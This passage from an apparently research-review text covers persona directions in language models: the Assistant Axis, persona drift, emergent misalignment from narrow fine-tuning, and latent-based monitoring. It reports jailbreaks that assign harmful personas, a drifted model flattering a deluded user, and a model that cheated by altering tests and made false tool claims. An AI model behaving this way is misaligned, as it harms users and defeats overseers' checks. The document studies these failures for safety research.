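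Even the share inside persona space may not reflect persona. In ordinary chats a model is nearly always the Assistant, so its activations must move along these components partly for other reasons. Nadaf's persona directions, for example, overlapped somewhat with directions for style and topic. A chat about poetry might move a model's activations towards the bard persona without changing the model's character.

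### How far the result depends on the choices behind it

PCA measures variance across the roles a researcher chooses, so the choice of roles matters a great deal. Suppose the variance of 8 in the earlier example arises because half the roles are fantastical and half are professional. If only one role in ten were fantastical, then with no change to the model, the variance along the first component would fall to 2.88, its share of the total would drop from 80% to 59%, and the participation ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2.3.

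A rare trait can nearly vanish in such an analysis. If 5 of 275 roles are malicious, and malice displaces them by 6 units along its own direction, that adds a variance of only about 0.64. The direction would rank below all three components in the example, even though a developer might care about it more than any of them. The 70% threshold makes this worse because it ignores the components in the remaining 30%, which may still matter for behaviour.

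Studies that use other lists of personas get different results. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a PCA of 385 trait directions in which the first component explained 37% of the variance and the second 22%. These components corresponded to intellectual competence and interpersonal warmth, two axes that psychologists had already found in human judgments of personality words. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), the vectors for eight reasoning-style personas, such as an "explorer", had a participation ratio between 1.85 and 3.74, depending on the model, out of a possible eight. All of these studies find fewer dimensions than the maximum possible, but the number of dimensions and what they represent differ between studies.

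The wording of the roles may matter too. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models tested, adding attributes to a persona's description brought the representations of different personas closer together. A map made from detailed biographies might therefore look more compact than one made from short prompts, even though the biographies describe more varied people.

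Averaging also makes the space look simpler. Suppose again that roles differ by variances of 8, 1 and 1, and that answers by the same role vary along 100 other directions, with a variance of 1 along each. Among single answers, the role accounts for 10 of the 110 units of variance, or 9%. Averaging 1,200 independent answers shrinks the other variation from 100 units to about 0.08, so the role accounts for almost all the variance and one component is again enough to explain 70% of it. With ten answers per vector, the other variation shrinks only to 10 units, and explaining 70% of the variance takes 43 components.

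Averaging suits the aim of isolating the role, but the resulting map describes only average characters. It leaves out the many ways in which one character's answers may vary. A higher dimension count can also come from noisier averages rather than richer personas. Knowing how many answers were averaged into each vector would show whether noise explains any of the gap between Llama and Gemma.

Including two vectors for some roles may have helped to produce the first component. One vector comes from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI, and the other from answers in which it doesn't. The difference between them is close to the difference that the first component seems to measure, so including both adds variance in that direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait vectors included no such pairs and their first component was similar, running from conscientious,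 methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

A useful control would be to group the same responses by question instead of by role and count the components again, because activations may vary mostly along a limited number of directions whatever the text is about. If questions also needed only 4 to 19 components, the low count would be a general property of averaged activations and little evidence about personas. Beckmann and Butlin, who are sympathetic to the idea of a low-dimensional persona space, call the evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

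### The Assistant Axis

Since the first component seemed to measure distance from the Assistant, Lu and colleagues also computed that direction directly. At each layer, they took

a = m(Assistant) − m(roles),

where m(Assistant) is the average activation of the default Assistant and m(roles) is the average of the vectors in which the model played a role fully. This is the same subtraction that yields a persona vector, with "being the Assistant" as the trait and many other characters as its opposite.

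The axis is similar but not identical to the first component. Their cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. At a cosine of 0.71, only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they intervened on the models with either direction, but they recommend that replications compute the axis by subtraction, because the first component might be something else in another model.

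The axis is fairly easy to recover in English, even with few roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasts the Assistant with five roles from the far end and obtains a vector with a cosine of 0.83 to the published axis. The Assistant vector's average cosine with the English one was 0.92 in languages with plenty of training text, but 0.71 in languages with little. A monitor built on the English axis may therefore work less well for users of those languages. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoder features for storytelling and role-play, uses a similar contrast only as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique" direction for the Assistant.

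To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer. The models usually take on such roles while still identifying themselves as AIs. For each role, the researchers used four system prompts and five questions about identity, including "Who are you?" and "What is your name?", and steered the models along the axis as they answered. Another model classified each answer as coming from an AI assistant or from someone else.

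Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Told to be a debugger and asked its name, unsteered Qwen said it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When steered, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both equally often. Stronger steering pushed the models towards mystical, theatrical prose. The far end of the axis is an average of many unlike characters, which may be why different models arrive at different ones.

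Steering in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant, makes models harder to talk out of character. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a jailbreak. Steering reduced the harmful answers significantly. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models mostly still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when asked how an eco-extremist could disrupt a business, the steered Llama suggested a boycott instead of sabotage.

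The main evaluation doesn't compare against random vectors of equal size, so general disturbance could explain some of the drop in harmful answers. It explains the identity test less well, because there is no obvious reason a random disturbance would produce a coherent identity such as Alex Carter, or would do so when the push is away from the Assistant. Gemma's base model also has nearly the same first component, so at least part of the map predates the Assistant.

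### Drift in conversation

A model can also move along the axis without steering or a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. The models under test had no system prompt. After each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the response and projected the average onto the axis.

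The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations but drifted towards the other end in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The model was especially likely to move away from the Assistant when users disclosed emotional distress, demanded that it reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience felt like, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept it close to the Assistant.

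To test how much a model's position on the axis depends on the latest user message, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning and used each vector to predict where the next response would fall. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position. The same vectors accounted for only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

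The regression alone doesn't quite establish that the latest message sets the position. Messages within a conversation resemble one another, so a vector for the latest message also contains information about the subject of the whole conversation, such as debugging or grief. We would expect a high R² whether the latest message or the conversation's subject set the position. Changing only the final message of a conversation would separate the two explanations.

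One case study comes close to such a test. The user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection fell. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the projection rose back into the Assistant's range. After several of these requests, Qwen refused in half of the runs to help obtain a fake passport, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time. Practical questions can evidently bring the Assistant back, but here it took more than one.

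Earlier turns can also affect the present persona directly. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. Beckmann and Butlin edited these results in a conversation where Qwen had drifted into claiming to be conscious, shifting those for the model's own past turns about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When they asked Qwen who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. The words of the conversation were unchanged, so the model's persona evidently depended partly on the stored results from its earlier turns. This was a small experiment on one conversation, but it counts against the view that only the latest message matters.

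In a second small experiment, they kept Qwen near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote its responses but did not intervene while it read the user's messages. The projections on the user's tokens hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that, while reading, the model uses the axis to represent the user instead of itself. If so, a monitor that averages over the whole conversation would mix the model's persona with its representation of the user, and should use only the response tokens.

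The finding that coding keeps models in character may not hold for longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as coding agents in long sessions and found persona drift. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. *ContextEcho* measures drift in what the models write, especially how they describe themselves and their tone, so it doesn't show whether they moved along the Assistant Axis. But 15 turns of chat about code is a weak test of what happens over hundreds of steps.

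### What one axis misses

Drift matters mainly if it leads to bad behaviour, and some of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggest that it can. In one, a user became convinced that they had discovered a new theory of machine consciousness and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen, by then far from the Assistant end, told the user that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

For a more systematic test, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 conversation openings. They recorded the model's position on the axis during its first response, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model.

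A correlation of that size means position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in compliance, so most of the difference between roles comes from something else. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Suppose the Assistant is at (5, 2), the angel at (−3, 4) and the demon at (−3, −4), where the first number is the position along the Assistant Axis and the second is something like benevolence. Both characters project to −3 on the axis, so distinguishing them requires a second direction, such as a persona vector for evil.

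Responses near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, whereas responses far from it sometimes did. A high projection is therefore fairly good evidence that a model will behave well, but a low projection shows only that the model has left its default persona. An alarm that goes off whenever the projection falls would detect the demon, but it would also interrupt a lot of harmless storytelling. Lu and colleagues' safeguard, which keeps the projection from falling below a set level, has the same limitation.

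The correlation doesn't show that position on the axis causes the harm, either. The role prompt is still in the conversation when the harmful request arrives, so telling a model to be a demon could lower its projection and raise its compliance without the first causing the second. The steering results on jailbreaks are better evidence of causation.

### Preferences need at least two dimensions

Demon and angel personas also have different preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) counted the dimensions of preference by testing how many directions could predict a persona's choices. This avoids one weakness of PCA, because a direction counts only if it helps predict behaviour.

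They repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks and let it pick one to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, a number that is higher the more often the model picked that task over others. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

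The vector captures more than the Assistant's preferences. The researchers gave Gemma an evil persona whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe only reproduced the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, its predictions from the evil persona's activations had a correlation of +0.24 with those utilities. The correlation is weak, but its positive sign suggests that the two personas partly share a way of representing what they like.

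To count directions, Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, then removed the new probe's direction and trained a third. They tested all three on about 20 personas that the probes had not seen in training. The first direction had a median correlation of 0.58 with each persona's own utilities, and the second had 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 for personas with positive values but only 0.16 for those whose prompts reversed the model's normal preferences. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the shifts in preference between personas need "at least a rank-2 subspace", meaning at least two independent directions.

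Two dimensions is a lower bound, and it is unclear what the second direction represents. When the researchers held out whole topics, such as mathematics or fiction, only the first direction predicted preferences on the missing topic. They think the later directions capture topic-specific details. The second direction might therefore represent which subjects a persona likes rather than a second general kind of liking. That would still be a real difference between personas, since a mathematician and a poet differ mostly in which subjects they like.

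The personas' choices also seem to vary along more than two dimensions. Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of 16 personas, including the default, on the same 500 tasks. The first two principal components explained 52% of the variance, so even this small set requires at least three to meet the 70% standard. This count doesn't rely on activations, but it too depends on the personas chosen, which the researchers had written to have varied tastes, with a slacker and a contrarian among them.

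Adding the preference vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's raised the chance that Gemma would choose the first task from about 1% to 99% across the range of strengths. Ablating the vector, however, left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, compared with 75–96% for ablating a random direction. The vector can control choices but isn't necessary for them, so either other directions carry the same information or the choice depends on something else.

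The vector's effect depends on which persona the model has adopted. In open-ended conversation, adding it to the evil persona raised a judge's evilness score from 3.1 to 4.9. Adding it to the Assistant changed the Assistant's behaviour in other ways but left the score at its minimum of about 1 at every strength. The vector makes each persona more like itself here, whereas on a simple map of personas the same step would have the same effect from any starting point. Predicting behaviour would therefore require knowing how the directions interact, as well as a persona's coordinates.

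These results come mostly from one model and from personas created by prompts. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering with it had almost no effect in a small pilot. When that Qwen model was fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe did not predict the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and the sadist's probe did not predict the Assistant's (0.05). However, a probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did work on versions that others had fine-tuned into various characters, including a covertly malicious one. Fine-tuning a model into a new character may sometimes reuse the directions that prompts reveal and sometimes create a different arrangement.

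## Checking whether the directions predate fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reuse a direction only if the model already has one. GPT-4o's training text included many villains before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. If it already had a direction for such characters, the coding tasks only needed to select a character, which should take far less data than building one.

A chat model first learns to predict text in pre-training, then learns to act as an assistant in post-training. The narrow fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment comes after both. A direction can therefore predate the misalignment and still come from post-training.

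### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, meaning many possible characters with a probability for each. Every later training example then works as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Characters likely to have given that answer gain probability and the others lose it:

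new probability ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the answer.

Suppose that the Assistant has a 98% chance of being a helpful expert, a 1% chance of being malicious and a 1% chance of being sarcastic. The expert would give ruinous car advice once in 1,000 answers, while the malicious and sarcastic characters would each give it half the time. After one such answer in training, the weights are 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 for the expert and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for each of the others. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 9% for the expert and about 46% for each of the others. After a second bad answer, the expert's probability falls to 0.02%. But if the user had asked for terrible advice, all three might give it half the time, and the probabilities would not change. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code did no broad harm when the user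 had requested the code.

Actual fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, and GPT-4o's fine-tuning took thousands of examples. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating. *The persona selection model* also allows for new skills. For example, no character on the internet knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so models have to learn it in post-training.

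They also leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour its character explains. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to write as Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, the model misleads the user even though neither character lies, and a researcher monitoring a dishonesty direction might detect nothing.

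If the view is right, a base model should already have directions for traits such as malice, and those directions should still work after post-training.

### Four traits traced through pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the directions predate fine-tuning in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout pre-training. From each of 17 checkpoints, mostly early, they extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour using contrasting descriptions of Alex. They then steered each checkpoint with its own vectors.

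Usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through pre-training, after roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. Steering toward evil reached its full effect almost immediately, whereas steering toward humour had little effect even at the end. The directions may have formed earlier, because extraction needs fluent text that shows the trait, which the earliest checkpoints couldn't write.

The published examples come from a checkpoint at 0.34%. When asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would make things nobody else could. When steered with the evil vector, the model wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

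The sycophancy examples are less convincing. In one, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The unsteered model had Alex guess that it was a good thing. The steered model wrote about happy clients who smiled at Alex and loved him, and the judge scored this 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, even though the unsteered answer looks more sycophantic. At this stage, the vector may encode something cruder, such as general approval, that later becomes part of sycophancy.

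The vectors also seem to have been refined gradually, since their cosine similarity with the final vectors rose steadily over pre-training, from about 0.3 for the earliest ones. At 0.3, the early vector's component perpendicular to the final one is 95% as long as the vector itself. One could remove the component along the final vector and steer with the rest, to see which part produces the effect.

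The behavior the vectors bring out also changed as pre-training went on. Sadism became more common in the evil answers used for extraction, and Alex became less likely in the sycophantic answers to avoid the problem with someone's view by answering indirectly.

Vectors from the base model also steered the finished chat model, although vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. The base-model result is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing directions. The vectors came from text about a man called Alex, yet they changed how the chat model answered as the Assistant.

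OLMo's post-training had three stages, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect of steering after each:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example conversations. Of the four traits, only impoliteness became harder to steer.
- Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became much less effective here.
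- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check. The effects fell only a little further.

The researchers conclude that pre-training sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts its strength. The drop in evil and sycophancy at the preference stage is more likely to reflect a weaker response to the traits than a change in their directions. If the chat model's evil direction had turned away from the base model's, the base model's vector would push partly the wrong way. But both traits also dropped when the researchers used vectors extracted from the post-trained models themselves.

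The replication on Apertus-8B fits the conclusion less well. The model's earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pre-training, too late to confirm the very early onset. Vectors from that checkpoint could already steer the base model, and early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked on the chat model. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pre-training tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. The researchers steered more weakly toward evil than toward the other two traits, which may have contributed, but later evil vectors did work at the same strength.

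### The Assistant Axis in base models

Selection is harder to argue for the Assistant than for evil, because post-training seems to create exactly that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. A base model has no Assistant to ask about, so they gave it the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and let it continue. They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

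Steering towards the Assistant end produced more speakers in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The two models differed in other traits. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

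In the base models, the direction was therefore already associated with helpful people. Lu and colleagues infer that its association with being an AI came later. If they are right, post-training changed the meaning of an existing direction.

They also compared the two versions of Gemma directly by having the base model read the chat model's role-play answers. The cosines between the two models' first three principal components were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The cosines between their vectors for each role were above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because role vectors are averages of raw activations, which probably have a lot in common whatever the role. Both models also read the same text, so the comparison, like Nadaf's, covers only how they read characters.

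Even a direction from pre-training may partly reflect earlier assistants. Marks and colleagues point out that text about existing chatbots enters the training data of later models and seems to influence their personas. A recent base model may therefore have learned part of its Assistant persona from text about chatbots that other companies post-trained.

### Which documents activate the persona latents

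Vetter and colleagues started with misaligned models and traced the relevant latents back to the kind of text that may have formed them. In all four of their models, training on subtly harmful answers amplified latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It suppressed latents for refusal, responses to crises, empathetic language and the assistant's identity.

The developers of these models haven't published their pre-training data, so the researchers substituted a million web documents from an open corpus, split equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 latents that could cause misalignment, they averaged the latent's activation over each document and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

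Some latents were most active on fan pages and stories about manipulative villains. Others were most active on text about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who describe their violence as self-defence. The latents for sarcasm were active on text with a mocking or cynical tone, whatever its subject. Deleting such documents before pre-training to prevent misalignment would also remove a lot of ordinary opinion writing and some victims' testimony.

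Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 documents made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents do carry the relevant signal. This doesn't show that the latent formed because of them, which would require adding or removing such documents during pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite a related experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who included more descriptions of badly behaved AIs in the pre-training data and got worse behaviour from the finished assistant. More descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect.

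### Whether human writing can cause misalignment

Every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning came from a language model. To test whether human writing can also cause it, Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 web documents for each of three latents and had a model write a user prompt that each document could answer. In the human version, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up each document but kept its content and tone. In the synthetic version, it used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. The table shows the share of misaligned and incoherent answers after training a model on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs based on one of its own latents. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.

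| Model | Learning rate | Human: misaligned | Human: incoherent | Synthetic: misaligned | Synthetic: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00001 | 0.4% | 46.5% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0001 | 2.3% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.00001 | 2.5% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0001 | 4.6% | 32.1% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The researchers conclude that human-written documents don't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic pairs with the same content do. This describes the results fairly, but the human documents may have failed to cause it because they damaged the models' ability to answer questions, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. In Gemma 3 at the lower learning rate, where the damage was milder, the two kinds of data caused about the same amount of misalignment. Each percentage is also based on only 240 answers, so 2.1%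 is five answers.

At the higher learning rate, synthetic pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, so choosing documents that activate the latent accounts for about 60% of the effect in Gemma 3 and 40% in Gemma 2. Vetter and colleagues say that the pairs' subject matter contributes the larger share, but in this comparison that is true only of Gemma 3. Gemma 2 also became misaligned in up to 10.8% of answers after training on pairs made for Gemma 3's latent, so the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of one model's dictionary.

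Under the persona selection model, human text might also fail because it doesn't connect the bad character to the Assistant. If a user asks for a profile of a villain and the Assistant writes one, this is little evidence that the Assistant is a villain, because a helpful assistant would do the same. Vetter and colleagues similarly interpret fine-tuning as binding a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role. They propose testing human-written answers in the usual question-and-answer format, which would show whether the format or the model-written phrasing matters. Answers in which the Assistant itself gives malicious advice would be the most informative.

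### What later training can still change

Every latent in Vetter and colleagues' study was in the dictionary before the misaligned training began, and some of them could make well-behaved models misbehave. Both must be true if fine-tuning selects existing directions. But the study searched only existing latents, so fine-tuning may also have added a new direction.

Marks and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own evidence. Representations that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates, in which case researchers would mostly find the pre-trained ones. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. But such features often concern refusal, false information or questions about the model's emotions, so they could still have a large influence on how an assistant behaves.

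One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to a task the model likes, calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails to one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas its base model usually put both outcomes near 50%. The post-trained model was writing as the user, so the result can't be explained by a strict version of selection, in which post-training changes only who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters.

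Training can also change how later layers respond to a direction while leaving the direction itself in place. In a base model, a strong projection onto an evil direction might lead to a villain's speech. After post-training, the same projection might lead to a refusal, and comparing only the two vectors would not reveal the change. Apertus's early evil vectors may have lost their effect on the chat model in this way, although the direction could also have rotated late in pre-training. A more direct test of selection is to take a vector from before the misaligned fine-tuning, measure how far the fine-tuning moves the model along it, and see whether reversing that movement restores the original behaviour.

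## Measuring how fine-tuning moves a model along a direction

To measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along a persona vector, a researcher runs the same prompts through the model before and after, averages the activations of each version at one layer, and subtracts the first average from the second. If v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the projection shift is

s = (m(after) − m(before)) · v.

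In the earlier toy case, evil and good answers differed by (2, 0, 2), which gave the unit vector (0.71, 0, 0.71). Suppose fine-tuning changes the average activation by (1, 2, 1). Then s = 1 × 0.71 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.71, or about 1.41. The evil and good averages are 2.83 apart, so the model has moved half that distance along this direction.

However, the whole change has a squared length of 1² + 2² + 1² = 6, and the projection accounts for only 2 of that. The other two thirds is in the second entry, which depended on the topic in the toy case, so reporting only s would leave out most of the change.

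A share of one third would be remarkable in a real model. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a random direction would on average account for 1/4,096 of the change's squared length, or about 0.02%. A persona vector could account for over 100 times as much as a random direction and still explain only 3% of the change. The researcher can't tell from the share alone which part of the change affected the behaviour. To find out, they have to subtract s times v from the fine-tuned model's activations and see whether the old behaviour returns.

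The result also depends on the text the two models process. If each model writes its own answers, evil answers will raise the projection partly because of their words, regardless of any change in the weights. To separate the two effects, the researcher can have the original model read the fine-tuned model's answers. Suppose the original model's average projection is 1 on its own answers and 3 on the fine-tuned model's answers, while the fine-tuned model's average is 4 on its own answers. The total shift is 3, of which 2 comes from the words and 1 from the change in weights. Measuring at the last token of the prompt also avoids the problem.

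### Models trained to have a character

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that persona vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Beckmann and Butlin don't say how accurate the predictions were. They add that the vectors for different traits shift together during fine-tuning, so a rise along the evil vector doesn't by itself show that evil is the trait that changed.

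Su and colleagues used the measure on models they had deliberately given a character. They had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on OpenAI's bad-advice data.

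Fine-tuning Qwen on the evil answers in the health data increased the projection of its activations onto the evil vector more than fine-tuning on the bad advice did, and the resulting model was also more evil. Within the data, larger shifts were associated with stronger evil expression after fine-tuning.

This is a good check that the measure works, but an easy one. The evil vector comes from contrasting prompts that call for malice with prompts that forbid it, and a model instructed to show "malicious intent" wrote the training answers, so the shift was almost bound to lie along the vector. The bad advice produced almost no misalignment in either of these models, so we learn little from the comparison about how well the measure detects emergent misalignment.

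### Which kinds of training produce the shift

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in a similar way, by measuring how much the average activation of the toxic persona latent rose. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects they tried, including health, law and mathematics, but not after fine-tuning on correct answers.

The rise in the latent's activation separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones without error. This is somewhat expected, because the researchers had chosen the latent partly for its rise in nine misaligned models of this kind. But the result shows that the rise isn't limited to one subject.

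A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of safety training. A higher misalignment score also needn't mean a change of persona. Before any fine-tuning, the version without safety training already scored 7% because it gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data raised the score to as much as three times that, but the bad answers were still mostly of the same few kinds.

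In all these experiments, the models learned to imitate text from a language model instructed to be wrong, and they could have picked up an attitude along with the mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes this less likely, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment grew during training, and much more in a version without safety training. A score carries little information, so they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

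Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and here it also suggested that the persona had changed. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona" instead, and they did so on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct answers. This evidence comes from text rather than activations because the toxic persona latent belongs to GPT-4o's autoencoder.

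### A rise before the behaviour changes

Real training data is rarely all bad, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75% bad examples. In both cases, the toxic persona latent had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

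The model may already have been misbehaving at 5%, but too rarely for the test to catch, or only on prompts the test didn't include. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers will pass a test of 500 answers about 61% of the time. Or a small rise in the latent may not affect behaviour at all.

The reward-hacking experiment somewhat supports the idea that the test missed something. The version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at programming also scored 0% on this test, although it misbehaved on others. The toxic persona latent was more active in it than in a version trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The latent's higher activity was therefore a correct sign of misbehaviour, but it didn't indicate what kind.

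Models can also learn to cheat without examples of cheating. A model in the o3-mini family, trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, came to cheat about 80% of the time because its grader didn't detect when it altered the tests. It also made more false claims about tools as training went on, while a copy trained with a stricter grader made fewer.

Wang and colleagues propose using such latents as an early-warning system. A developer would first need to know how much a latent's activation rises during harmless training. The models fine-tuned on correct advice give some idea of that baseline, but a company's ordinary training is longer and much more varied. The experiments also don't show whether any company monitors its frontier models this way.

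### Training the model back

Further fine-tuning can quickly remove misalignment caused by earlier fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

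The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. This makes sense if the malicious disposition and the coding habit are partly separate, since good health advice is evidence against a malicious character but contains nothing about code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were also still above their original level after 180 steps.

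A quick recovery can also come partly from differences in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They conclude that length also explains much of the apparently rapid recovery, although models still recovered when trained on length-matched data.

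Answer length can distort the projection shift too. If fine-tuning makes answers longer, an average over response tokens will include more text from late in the answer, which may have a different projection for reasons unrelated to character. Averaging over only the first 50 tokens of every answer would remove this difference.

Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of misalignment in the weights by tracking how sharply the fine-tuned add-on changed direction between checkpoints. Earlier work had found a sudden turn when misalignment began. Rao and colleagues saw a turn at around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later rounds, the weights turned repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Tracking changes in a model's weights therefore seems a poor substitute for measuring movement along a direction with a known effect.

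### Why training might favour a persona

A persona is an efficient way to fit the data if it makes all the bad examples more likely at once. Suppose each of 6,000 examples pushes the model one unit towards malice and one unit in a direction of its own, such as a false claim about one medicine. The pushes towards malice add up to 6,000 units. The other pushes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so they add up to about √6,000, or 77 units.

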